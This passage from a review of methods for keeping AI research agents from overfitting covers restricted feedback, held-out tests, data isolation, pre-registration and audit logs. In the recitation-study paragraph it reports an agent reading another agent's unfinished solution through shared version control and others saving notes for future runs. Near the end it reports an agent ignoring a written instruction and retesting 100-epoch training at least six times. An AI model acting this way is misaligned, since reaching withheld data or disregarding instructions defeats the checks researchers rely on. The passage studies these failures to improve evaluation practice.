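Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested an even stricter limit on feedback with research agents built on Claude Opus. The agents were told only whether each model had improved on the previous best. On all eight datasets, from census records to language modelling, they did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw the full scores.

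It had little overfitting to fix, though, because the agents with full scores did not noticeably overfit either. Their validation sets had at least 5,000 items, compared with as few as 16 in Hu and Tang's experiment. The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score above all else. In that setup, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

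Restricting the feedback also makes it possible to calculate a margin of error for the chosen model. For the j-th improvement, it is

margin = √( ln(2N / δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of validation items, N is the number of answer sequences that could have led to that improvement, and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 50 queries, at most seven improvements and 5,000 items, the margin rises from 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement to 4.7 for the seventh. With the bank's 200 complaints as the validation items, it would rise from 12 to 23 points. Limiting queries can't make up for a small test set, and it provides no evidence about other datasets.

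### Withheld data and models

How much a held-out test widens the evidence depends on what the developers withhold. A benchmark from another source tests whether the finding holds on other data, and a larger model tests whether it holds at larger scale. Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures included both and has some of the best evidence that held-out tests can work.

Developers often hold out too few test cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that improved other agents while 19 of 100 test cases stayed hidden. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 points on the hidden ones, which the paper defends as evidence of generalization. But a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases means only two more passed. Most of the project's other hidden sets had four to eight cases, and the paper acknowledges that those could detect little besides gross failure.

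It is also hard to keep data hidden from an agent that can use a command line. In the recitation study, Askarbekuly and colleagues found that one agent had read another's unfinished solution through a shared version-control system, and that others had saved notes for future runs. They discarded the contaminated runs and gave each new run a fresh copy of the project without the test data. Memorised answers disappeared, but they had made several other changes at the same time, so the study can't show how much the isolation contributed.

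A safer method is to create the withheld data after the search. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a forecasting project in which the researchers assembled the final test period only after the agent had finished.

A held-out test also stops being independent if the agent keeps revising its method until the method passes. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes agents that search for ways to make other agents more efficient. Each change has to help in more than one development environment, and if the combined system fails the final held-out test, the developers reject it without letting the agents adjust it.

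### Registered thresholds, logs and matching claims to tests

Registering a success threshold in advance prevents an agent from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results. In *rTaste*, every experiment had such a threshold, so the study can't show what difference registration made. Askarbekuly and colleagues registered their own predictions, so readers can see that the better transfer of Codex's programs was unexpected. But registration doesn't make an experiment larger, and an agent can still register a threshold for an experiment that uses one seed on one dataset.

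Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the logs and code from automated research. Their auditor was much more accurate with these files than without them, but still far from reliable. Auditors can find discarded runs and datasets in the logs, but nobody has tested whether requiring logs makes agents run wider experiments.

Another approach is to instruct agents to match each claim to its test, or to have reviewers check that they do. ResearchArena told agents in its guidelines to use multiple datasets if they claimed generalization, but about half of the papers were still underpowered. AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations noticed claims that went beyond the evidence, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, which can make a paper more accurate but don't add evidence.

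Written instructions are unreliable even when they are specific. Chandran and colleagues wrote in their instruction file that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and that the agent should not test it again, but the agent tested it at least six times across several runs. In their main experiments, Bertran and colleagues protected their validation data by keeping the files out of the agent's workspace instead of relying on instructions.
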